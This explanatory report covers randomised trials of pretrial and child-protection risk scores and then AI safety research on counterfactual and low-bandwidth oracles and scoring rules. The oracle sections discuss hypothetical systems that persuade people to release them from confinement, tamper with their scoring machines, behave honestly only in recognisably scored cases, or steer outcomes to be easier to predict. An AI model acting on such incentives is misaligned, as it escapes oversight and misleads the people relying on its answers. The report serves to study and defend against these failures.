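Dane County, Wisconsin, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2017. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report early results from what they believe is the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges in real criminal cases.

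A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the scores for all of them. In even-numbered cases, the commissioner and both lawyers got a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked printing. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county was making many other changes at the time, such as introducing text-message reminders, as Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. These changes reached both groups in the trial equally, whereas a before-and-after comparison would have mixed up their effects with the effect of the score.

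The early results cover the first cases of 1,891 people. The intervals below are 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the published counts.

| | Score hidden (943) | Score shown (948) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | 0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New offence | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
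| New violent offence | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the commissioner agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, which is more than chance would explain. This did not show in the overall decisions because two opposite changes cancelled out. According to counts in the paper's 2024 preprint, when the recommendation was cash bail, the commissioner required it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the commissioner required cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it. Similar changes may also have cancelled out in the totals from Kentucky and Travis County.

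*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover all 30 months. Among people with the second-highest score for new offences, the commissioner set signature bonds in 45 per cent of cases when the score was visible and 58 per cent when it was not. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants with visible scores had a new offence, compared with 27 per cent of the others. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, violent offences and days in jail.

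Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score poorly distinguished risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. They measured this only among people who spent some time out of jail, so censoring may have hidden a larger difference. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would miss court or offend if released on a signature bond but not if given cash bail. If so, requiring cash bail from 13 more of every 100 high scorers would prevent less than one bad outcome, and the score would be self-defeating but the effect would be too small to notice.

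Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the score made the commissioner's decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe whether a person who had to pay bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but random assignment partly solves this problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, in which case the good outcome is recorded, or unnecessary cash bail. So if the share with a signature bond and no new offence is one point higher in one group, the share with unnecessary bail must be about one point lower in that group.

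In Imai and colleagues' published counts, that recorded share was 52.4 per cent without the score and 53.1 per cent with it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points, which is well within chance. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, and estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the commissioner's own decisions did. In the cases with hidden scores, the formula recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time and the commissioner required it 25 per cent of the time. Making the recommendations binding would have meant bail for more people in Dane County, although it would have released more people in Kentucky.

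### What the null result leaves open

The 1,891 early cases were around 40 per cent of those in the trial, which implies about 4,700 in total. With that many, the margin of error for new offences is about 2.6 percentage points. Showing the score therefore probably did not raise new offences by more than about 4 points, but it could have raised them by 2. This report's earlier rough estimate for pretrial scores was 0.4 extra offences per 100 defendants, which is far too few for this trial to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a one-point change, the trial would have needed about 32,000 cases in each group. Dane County had about 2,200 eligible hearings a year, so that would have taken about 29 years.

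An overall average can also hide a self-fulfilling forecast, because opposite effects on high and low scorers can cancel out. To test for one, researchers would compare people with the same score across the trial's two groups, and each comparison would have fewer cases than the whole trial.

The trial counted new offences and missed court dates only until a defendant's case closed. As the pretrial section described, jail may do much of its damage later, through lost jobs and guilty pleas that add points to the next score. Imai and colleagues analysed only each person's first case, which leaves out the later hearings where those points would matter. The full trial includes those hearings, but it randomised cases instead of people. The same man could have his score hidden in March and shown in September, so it is difficult to trace the long-run effect of either. Showing the score left the average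 number of days in jail roughly unchanged, which is some reassurance.

The commissioner's experience with the scores could also have reduced the difference between the groups. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who heard the great majority of cases, told Greiner and colleagues that as he got used to the scores, he became better at guessing them in cases where he couldn't see them. To the extent that he guessed correctly and acted on his guesses, the trial compared printed scores with ones he had guessed. This would shrink any measured effect towards zero, more so the longer the trial ran. The trial also estimates the effect of withholding the printout from someone used to seeing it, which may be smaller than the effect of never introducing the score.

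Hanson's opinion of the tool illustrates the risk of relying on users' impressions. He called it the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on any outcome, he said he would "be astonished".

The same researchers started three more trials in another state. These trials assign each person permanently to one group, which should make them better for tracing effects from one arrest to the next. Griffin and colleagues said in 2024 that the researchers would report combined results later.

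### A child-protection score that reduced injuries

A trial in a large Colorado county had a very different result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Each morning a team reads the new reports, looks up the families' histories and chooses about 30 per cent of the reports for a visit.

For a random half of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant below 0.5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant 48 per cent. The formula used past records, nearly all of which the workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases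 where it was available. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

The trial included 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills linked the 3,431 children reported in the first year to statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were hidden from workers averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries. The average was 0.06 lower, or 29 per cent, where workers could see the score. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 per cent lower to about 51 per cent lower, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

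Visits for cancer and COVID did not fall, which makes it less likely that families avoided hospitals for fear of another report. Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance to restrict the hospital analysis to the first year, but the main result also holds in the full sample.

The agency investigated about as many families with the score as without it, and workers did not investigate more children with high scores, but they did choose different families. In their notes, workers paid more attention to the new allegation, to the other children in the report and to who had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that a ready-made summary of the family's past let workers concentrate on the present. If so, the benefit came partly from having a score at all, whatever its value, and a reaction function would not capture that part.

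Whether the score was self-defeating depends on which outcome it is used to predict. It also predicted hospital harm, although its developers had not trained it to. The reduction in harm appeared to be largest among the highest-scoring fifth of children, so the score was partly self-defeating as a forecast of injury.

The trial found no clear change in removals to foster care, which the score was built to predict. But only 2.2 per cent of the children were removed during the trial, and the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.8 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a rise or fall of a third.

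The agency decides whether to remove a child, so a score that predicts removal could easily become self-fulfilling if workers removed children because of high scores. The Colorado county reduced this risk by showing the score only to the teams that chose which families to visit. The investigators who later recommended removals could not see it.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which suggests that the risk is real. The trial randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. A forecast of foster care would therefore have been self-fulfilling, while a forecast of maltreatment would have been self-defeating. The children may have been better off with both changes, so a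 self-fulfilling forecast is not always harmful.

### Forecasting the outcome under a stated decision

Hiding a score shows what happens when officials decide without it, but officials still intervene in those cases. In Dane County, a quarter of defendants with hidden scores had to pay cash bail. An official deciding whether to help someone needs to know what would happen without the help, which hiding the score doesn't show.

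*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proposes counterfactual models that predict *Y*<sup>0</sup>, the outcome under a baseline decision, which is usually to do nothing. An ordinary model predicts *Y*, the outcome for people with features *X* under whatever mix of decisions officials made in the past. For a child-protection hotline, the counterfactual score could be the chance of another report within six months if nobody investigates this one.

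Suppose a court has records on 2,000 defendants, 1,000 of whom have missed court before. Officers drove most of those 1,000 to their hearings.

| | Given a lift | Not given a lift | Ordinary score | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court before | 90 of 900 missed | 50 of 100 missed | 14% | 50% |
| Never missed court | 10 of 100 missed | 180 of 900 missed | 19% | 20% |

The ordinary model gives people with a history of missing court the lower score, because lifts got most of them to their hearings. If the court gave its lifts to the group with the higher score, it would take lifts away from people who need them and give them to people who mostly don't. With 1,000 lifts for the higher-scoring group and none for the people with a history of missing court, missed hearings would rise from 330 to 600. Yet on the old records the ordinary model is perfectly calibrated, and the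 counterfactual model looks badly wrong because it predicts 50 per cent for a group in which 14 per cent missed court.

The simplest way to fit a counterfactual model is to train it only on people who received the baseline decision, as in the fourth column. Testing it is harder, because those people may be unlike the rest. Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of how officials decided. For the average baseline outcome, it takes the mean over everyone of

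*m*(*X*) + (1 − *T*)(*Y* − *m*(*X*))/(1 − *π*(*X*))

Here *m*(*X*) is the predicted outcome without treatment for someone with features *X*, *T* is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and *π*(*X*) is the chance that officials treat someone with those features. The estimator needs only one of the two models, *m* or *π*, to be right. Suppose *m* wrongly predicts that 30 per cent of people who have missed court before will miss it again without a lift. Among the 100 who had no lift, it predicts 30 misses, but 50 occur. Officials left out only one person in ten, so each of these 100 people stands for ten. The 20 unexpected misses therefore count as 200 out of 1,000, which adds 20 points and gives the correct 50 per cent. If *m* had been right, its errors would have averaged zero, and a mistake in *π* would not have biased the estimate.

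Another advantage of a counterfactual forecast is that acting on it does not make it false. If a defendant has a 50 per cent chance of missing court without a lift, that remains true after an officer provides one. The forecast could still affect its own accuracy if the defendant behaved differently because he learned of it, or if the resulting decision changed his record before the next hearing.

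The method assumes that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose officers skipped those 100 people because they knew that most of them had cars. If 70 per cent of the other 900 would have missed court without a lift, the true baseline risk is 68 per cent, but both the model and the doubly robust test would estimate it at 50 per cent. No check on the records could reveal the error. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested, but think it may be reasonable for hotlines where the data contain most of what the workers know.

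That is less plausible for a court, where a defence lawyer may mention a job or a family that never enters the database. The Colorado trial also gives some reason to doubt it for hotlines, because the trial's benefits seem to have come from workers noticing details that their score left out. A model that used only the score's inputs would miss the details the workers acted on.

The method also needs some untreated people of every kind. If the law requires an investigation whenever a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, the records contain no such cases that weren't investigated. Coston and colleagues leave out cases where the decision is nearly certain. A successful score could create more of these gaps in the records. If the court in the example started giving a lift to everyone who had missed court before, it would soon have no recent data on how often they come to court without a lift.

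### Why agencies stop hiding the score

Randomly withholding the score, or the help, would fill such gaps without the assumption about hidden factors, but it can harm the people who go without. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score kept about 20 children from being among the most harmed 1 per cent. If that is right, a similar number in the half of the trial without the score suffered serious harm that it might have prevented. Withholding the score could be defended when the trial began because nobody knew whether it would help or harm, but that defence is much weaker once the results are in. The Colorado county began showing workers every family's score on 30 March 2022, the day after the trial ended.

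Dane County ended randomization before it had the final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print scores for all eligible defendants from 3 January 2020. The county learned the final results four years later, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the score as a tool that commissioners may use. The finding of no benefit and no harm gave the county little reason to drop the score, and by then the county already had trained staff and a commissioner who liked it.

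Politics can end a trial even sooner. Two Iowa counties began using the PSA in 2018 for a planned Harvard study that needed four years of data. Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that after the legislature and governor acted that year, the project shrank to what a spokesperson for the score's funder called "a short-term program evaluation".

One compromise is to hide the score permanently in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. In Dane County that would be about 110 hearings a year, and each year's estimate of their rate of new offences would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points. Kentucky books roughly 150,000 people into jail a year. If each had a scored hearing, the same 5 per cent would give a margin of about one point, so this makes much more sense for a state than for a county.

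Such a group could also protect a score from its own influence during retraining. In the invented county where retraining raised the score from 0.2 to 0.4, the arrest rate among cases with hidden scores would stay at 20 per cent, and a tool retrained only on those cases would stay at 0.2. AI researchers have proposed the same method for oracles, using random "erasure events" in which an oracle's answer is hidden and then used to score the oracle. The protection would be incomplete in a court, because a judge who has seen thousands of scores can guess the hidden one, and a defendant whose score is hidden today may have a conviction that an earlier score helped to produce.

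## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

Developers can hide some of an oracle's answers at random and reward it only for those. The oracle still answers every question, but it has nothing to gain from how people react to the answers they read.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this design the counterfactual oracle. They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers. For both designs they assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it from its confinement. Release would bring it the highest reward, so an oracle rewarded in the usual way would give that answer to every question.

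### How the reward works

1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o* without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually people do read it. Before they look, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off.
4. Occasionally a random device hides the answer, which is called an erasure event. An automatic system waits for the result, compares it with the hidden answer and pays a reward for accuracy.

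The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which pays most on average for an honest forecast, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

If the device hides a share *ε* of answers, the average reward is *ε* times the average score in hidden cases, so it doesn't depend on what readers do. In a hidden case the answer can't affect the outcome, so the scoring rule's condition holds, and the best answer is the average value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

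In the earlier example of the founder, investors will read a forecast of her startup's success, and forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both make themselves true. In a worked version, Heitzig sets the chance of success at 0.4 if the oracle gives no forecast. Suppose the device hides one answer in ten.

| Forecast | Average penalty if always read and scored | Average penalty if scored only when hidden |
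|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.049 |

Ordinary scoring favours the two self-fulfilling forecasts. Scoring only hidden answers favours 0.4, because a forecast nobody reads can't attract investors or drive them away. The oracle also gains nothing from a message that would persuade people to release it. If people read the message, the reward is already fixed at zero, and if they don't, the message is scored as a bad forecast.

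The oracle must not be able to influence the random device. With squared error, a hidden answer earns zero at best, while an answer that people read always earns zero. An oracle that could influence the device would therefore score better by making sure people read its answers. Adding a bonus to every hidden answer would instead give it an incentive to keep its answers hidden.

### Two simulations

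Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. With no public forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. With a public forecast, each company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on them fell to zero.

The counterfactual oracle's public forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would make 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and the company then makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle retrained on public results would move towards predicting 10.5, which is correct once announced because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual design sacrifices accuracy about the actual outcome so that the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

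Armstrong later compared several designs in a simpler simulation. An oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and its penalty is the squared error. The outcome varies around an average that depends on the prediction. Predictions of −2 and 4 are both self-fulfilling on average, but outcomes vary much more around 4. Armstrong also included a trap at 2.5, which stands for an answer that gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking people. Hiding an answer has the same effect as announcing 0, which makes the outcome 1 on average.

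| How the oracle learns | Answer it reaches | Average outcome when people read it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all past outcomes | 4 (69% of runs) | 4 | 16 |
| | −5 (31% of runs) | −8 | 9 |
| Tries 101 answers, keeps the most accurate | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers, keeps the most accurate | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| Averages outcomes from hidden cases only | 1 | 2 | 2 |

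The first oracle does not account for its own influence, like a court tool retrained on its own results, and has the largest errors. The second finds the trap. The third, a low-bandwidth oracle, misses it only because 2.5 isn't a whole number. Its error is half that of the counterfactual oracle in the last row, but it achieves this by steering outcomes. It chooses −2 and −3 over 4 only because outcomes there are easier to predict.

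Both simulations confirm the algebra. Neither includes a system capable of modelling its readers or looking for a way around the rules.

### The design as ordinary machine learning

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as online supervised learning. The oracle learns from questions paired with correct answers, called labels, and its own answers play no part in producing those labels. It keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt as the world changes. The training examples are a random selection of the questions people ask, and an erasure event means that the random device has picked a question for training.

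Everitt and colleagues use causal graphs to show the effect on incentives. In their graph of an ordinary oracle, the answer affects the reward through the state of the world. They draw the counterfactual oracle as two graphs, and a weighted coin toss determines which one applies. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to the reward. When nobody reads the answer, there is no arrow from the answer to the world. So the oracle never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

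*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this design as a twin network, a graph containing two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the copy where nobody reads the answer affects the reward.

The argument depends on there being no causal influence in reality where the diagram has no arrow. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with even if no person read its answer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, would not optimise for tampering. He saw the worry as a problem of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system pursues the objective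 its developers trained it on.

Wei Dai explained in response why this doesn't settle the matter. One system might aim to give answers close to the label, and another might aim to make the scoring machine report a low error. They behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper, so training can't distinguish between them. Even the first system might try to change the label. Wei Dai had written that self-confirming predictions couldn't happen under this design, but withdrew the claim after this exchange.

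### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle's answers are always read and scored. Its developers protect themselves by limiting what it can say. They might allow only "yes" and "no", or only messages shorter than the shortest one they think could do harm.

Suppose the list names the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the chosen company's eventual rank. Choosing the best performer earns 1 and choosing the worst earns 0.

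An oracle is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it just by naming a company, but naming a company can raise the company's share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". The list of possible answers includes a blank, and the answer that would be best if the blank were shown must still be best when the oracle's answer is shown.

Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 5, 4 and 1 per cent if the oracle gave a blank answer. If being named adds half a percentage point, naming the second company lifts its rise only to 4.5 per cent, so the first company is still the only winning answer. If being named adds three points, the second company would rise by 7 per cent and beat the first. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming either of the first two, and its choice decides which one does best. The people asking would need to know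 roughly how strong this effect was to tell whether their question was safe.

Limiting the length of an oracle's answers can fail to prevent harm if the answers are combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a question with 1,024 possible answers, split between two oracles that each choose from 32. Some combinations may be harmful even if every half-answer is harmless. They consider this safe only if the developers can score the first oracle before asking the second. For the same reason, each reward must depend only on the next answer, or a single oracle could spread a harmful message over many questions.

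People act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can be tested on how well its advice works. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle which of several research projects to fund, then funding its choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out than the random one. A counterfactual oracle couldn't learn from this question unless someone also funded the projects it chose when its answers were hidden.

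### Whether enough cases are hidden

Learning only from hidden answers is slow. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that it can be expensive and wastes opportunities to learn. An organisation that asked 1,000 questions a year and hid 1 per cent of the answers would get about ten training examples a year. Hiding half of the answers would provide more examples, but the organisation would lose half the answers it wanted.

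Developers could start by training the oracle on historical data. Those data predate the oracle, so they contain no cases in which its answers affected the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that two different systems could fit them equally well, one that predicts what happens after people read its answer and one that predicts what happens if they don't. Cases in which the answer is hidden can distinguish the two. In the company simulation, the first system would predict a profit of 10.5 where the hidden result was 6. A few hundred hidden answers might therefore be enough to correct an oracle that had already learned most of what it needed from historical data, though nobody knows whether this is true for a capable system.

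Hidden cases might also differ from normal ones, and an oracle that could recognise them might answer honestly there and manipulate people everywhere else. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the scored questions cannot differ noticeably from the rest if the device chooses at random after the system has answered and the system can't predict the choice. A system that performs well on one set should then perform well on the other.

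This works well for common errors but less well for rare ones. If an oracle gave a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, and developers hid 1 per cent of answers, then for every million questions they would score, on average, one disastrous answer, and people would read about 99.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an oracle whose real answers are never hidden. It learns how the world works from cases in which people read its answers, then chooses the answer that would score best in an imagined world where people always see a blank screen. Blank screens never occur in the data, so the oracle has to infer what would happen if one did. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. Developers would have no hidden cases to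 check the oracle's inference against.

### When the hidden answer gets out

Hiding an answer does nothing if people can get it elsewhere. In Dane County, a court commissioner became good at guessing the scores he wasn't shown. People denied an oracle's answer can ask again, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If people did this, the first oracle's best answer would forecast a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

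Rubi and Johannes doubt that this rule would be kept by people who want every answer and can reword the question. The answer to a related question might also reveal the hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows one erasure event to cover several questions, with the scores added together. Hiding the answers to related questions together would prevent some of these leaks, but someone would have to recognise in advance which questions were related.

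A rule inside one organisation can't control another organisation's oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer but people read the other oracle's.

Take the fictional company that makes 6 without a forecast, and suppose that when one oracle's answer is hidden, investors respond to the other's. If the second oracle predicts 6, the first learns from its hidden cases to predict 7.8. The second then learns to predict 8.88, and the two forecasts climb towards 10.5, the same self-fulfilling forecast that an ordinary retrained oracle would reach. If each oracle's answer is independently hidden a tenth of the time, both are sometimes hidden together, and the forecasts settle at about 9.5, still far above the 6 the company would make without a forecast.

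If both oracles used the same random device, the forecasts would return to 6, but the two companies would have to agree to this. Rubi and Johannes also consider asking an oracle what would happen in a world where no oracle can exist. They don't know how to train an oracle to answer this, because developers can't create that world on random occasions and observe the result. The answers would also be less useful for some purposes. For example, a forecast of a world without AI would not help anyone choose policies for delaying advanced AI.

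Even so, two counterfactual oracles are not quite as worrying as one ordinary oracle. Neither is rewarded for the effect of its own answer, so neither has a reason to choose the outcome that is easiest to predict. In the founder's case, their answers would fall from 0.4 through 0.31 and 0.27 towards 0.1 because of where they started and how investors react, and the startup would probably still fail.

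### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so such a forecast "describes the wrong world". With his numbers, a counterfactual oracle reports that the founder's chance is 0.4, but once she and her investors have read this, her chance is about 0.31. He prefers a forecast that is still true after people have read it, and when there are several such forecasts, he reports a set of them.

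The objection is right about what the answer means, but a forecast of a different world can still be useful. A counterfactual risk score estimates how likely a defendant would be to miss court without a lift, which helps an officer decide whether to offer one. Similarly, the founder could treat 0.4 as her chance before anyone reacted to a forecast.

Unlike a counterfactual risk score, which specifies a decision such as giving no lift, a counterfactual oracle specifies only that nobody reads its answer. This is a weakness because people may still act on whatever else they know, as the commissioner did in Dane County.

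*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if an oracle gives more than a 50 per cent chance of many infections. Infections are few with distancing and many without it, so no ordinary forecast can be correct, as with the court that supervises defendants at a forecast of 0.5.

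A counterfactual oracle's forecast depends on what policymakers would do without one. If they would do nothing, it predicts many infections, and they respond to the forecast by imposing distancing. But suppose they would impose distancing as a precaution. The oracle then predicts few infections, because it is forecasting what happens if nobody reads its answer. Policymakers read the forecast, decide that distancing is unnecessary, and infections rise. The oracle had no incentive to cause this, and it correctly answered the question it was trained on.

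### Questions that suit the design

A counterfactual oracle is easiest to use for questions like next month's rainfall, where the outcome is nearly the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. An ordinary oracle would also have no reason to distort that forecast to change the rain, but it could still gain from a message that persuaded people to release it.

A machine must also be able to check the answer to the question in cases where the oracle's answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns something useful only if doctors test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. Long waits before scoring bring a further risk. Wei Dai points out that an oracle might predict that a hostile AI or government will take control of the data used to score it. The oracle would then score best by giving whatever answer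 that future controller would reward, which could harm the person asking now. This risk is presumably greater for questions that take decades to resolve.

In *Contest*, Armstrong offered a prize in 2019 for questions that were both safe and useful. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. A laboratory might ask what report its research team would produce after a year of work on a problem. If the device hides the answer, the team does the year's work and the scoring system compares the team's report with the oracle's. Otherwise the team reads the oracle's version and saves a year.

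Heitzig's objection has little force here, because the laboratory is asking what would happen if the team worked without the oracle. However, the laboratory has to pay for a full year's work whenever the device hides an answer. Wei Dai also worries that an oracle unable to predict people exactly might approximate them with something that reasons like a person but has different values. Such an error could do more harm in a long report than in a single number.

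The design is only partly suited to warnings. Holtman notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they hope its predictions will help them prevent what it predicts. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy has the opposite incentive, since it gets more reward if the disaster it predicts happens. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because it loses no reward when people act on its warning, for example when engineers repair a dam that it gave a 30 per cent chance of failing this winter.

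But the engineers also need to know whether to drain the reservoir or reinforce the wall, and how much risk would remain after each. A low forecast must also come with its assumptions, because the dam may be safe only if the engineers carry out repairs they had already planned. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes a separate forecast for each action. In the Covid example, the oracle would predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts would still be correct after policymakers read them and chose distancing.

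This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If the forecast frightened people into staying at home, even the forecast for "no distancing" could change the number of infections. Also, policymakers can take only one of the two actions, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

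## Scoring rules and training methods that remove the reward for steering

If an oracle's answer is hidden, the person who asked can't use it. Researchers have therefore also looked for scoring rules and training methods that would let people read every forecast without rewarding the oracle for influencing how they react.

Proper scoring rules alone do not remove the reward for steering. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster who knows the reaction function and wants the best possible score. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the forecaster's actual probability is the only way to get the best expected score when the forecast does not affect the outcome. The paper's first result is that, for any such rule and any probability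 between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that probability as its only fixed point but gives a different forecast a better score.

The proof starts from a world in which any forecast probability becomes the true probability. Some forecast nearer to certainty then scores better than the chosen one, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. The next step is to weaken the influence of forecasts very slightly, so that only the chosen probability still comes exactly true. This barely changes the scores, so the forecast nearer to certainty still scores better.

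For example, suppose a newspaper's oracle forecasts the chance *p* of a run on a bank, and readers' reactions make the true chance *R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.25*p*. The only fixed point is 0.4, which has an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecast of 0.35 lowers the true chance to 0.3875 and has an average squared error of about 0.239. The oracle scores slightly better by understating the risk, because this makes a run rarer and so easier to predict. Lowering the forecast below 0.35 adds more error through inaccuracy than it removes by making the outcome more predictable.

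Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such cases are typical. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

With squared error, the best-scoring forecast *p* satisfies *p* − *R*(*p*) = slope × (*p* − 0.5), unless it is 0 or 1, where the slope is that of the reaction function *R* at *p*. In the bank example, both sides equal −0.0375. The forecast therefore differs from the true probability by at most *L*/2, where *L* is the steepest slope of *R*. If *L* is below 1, the forecast is also within *L*/(2(1 − *L*)) of the fixed point.

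A forecast can reach both limits. If *R*(*p*) = 0.125 + 0.25*p*, the best-scoring forecast is 0, although a run then happens one time in eight and the fixed point is one in six. When the reaction function is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 or more, the best-scoring forecast is generally 0 or 1. This is why the optimal score in the first invented county was 0.

At the slopes of 0.03 to 0.11 estimated earlier for pretrial scores, a forecaster that fully exploited its influence would misstate the risk by at most 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues found larger errors when they simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random reaction functions. The straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. But their figures imply an average influence of about 0.56 on the same scale as the slope, many times the pretrial estimate.

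The limits depend on the steepest slope of the reaction function, so they offer no protection where the function jumps at a cut-off. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast is correct, and a forecast of exactly 70 per cent scores best, with an average squared error of 0.13, against at least 0.41 for any forecast that triggers the extra care. An oracle that maximised its score would forecast 70 per cent, and 90 of every 100 such patients would die instead of 20.

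### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with only two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can keep the error as small as one likes for any known limit on the slope. Their rule makes the penalty for a mistake grow exponentially with the forecast. To hold the error to one percentage point at a slope of 0.25, the penalty for a small mistake near a forecast of two thirds must be about 65 times the penalty for the same mistake near one half. A system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast badly near one half, where the penalty is so small. They also prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no rule gives the guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the slope when the slope is small.

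The exponential rule still favours one fixed point over another. In the founder's case, it would reward the highest self-fulfilling forecast, so the outcome would depend on how the question was worded. An oracle asked for her chance of success would answer about 0.9. If it were asked for her chance of failure instead, it would also answer about 0.9, and her company would probably fail.

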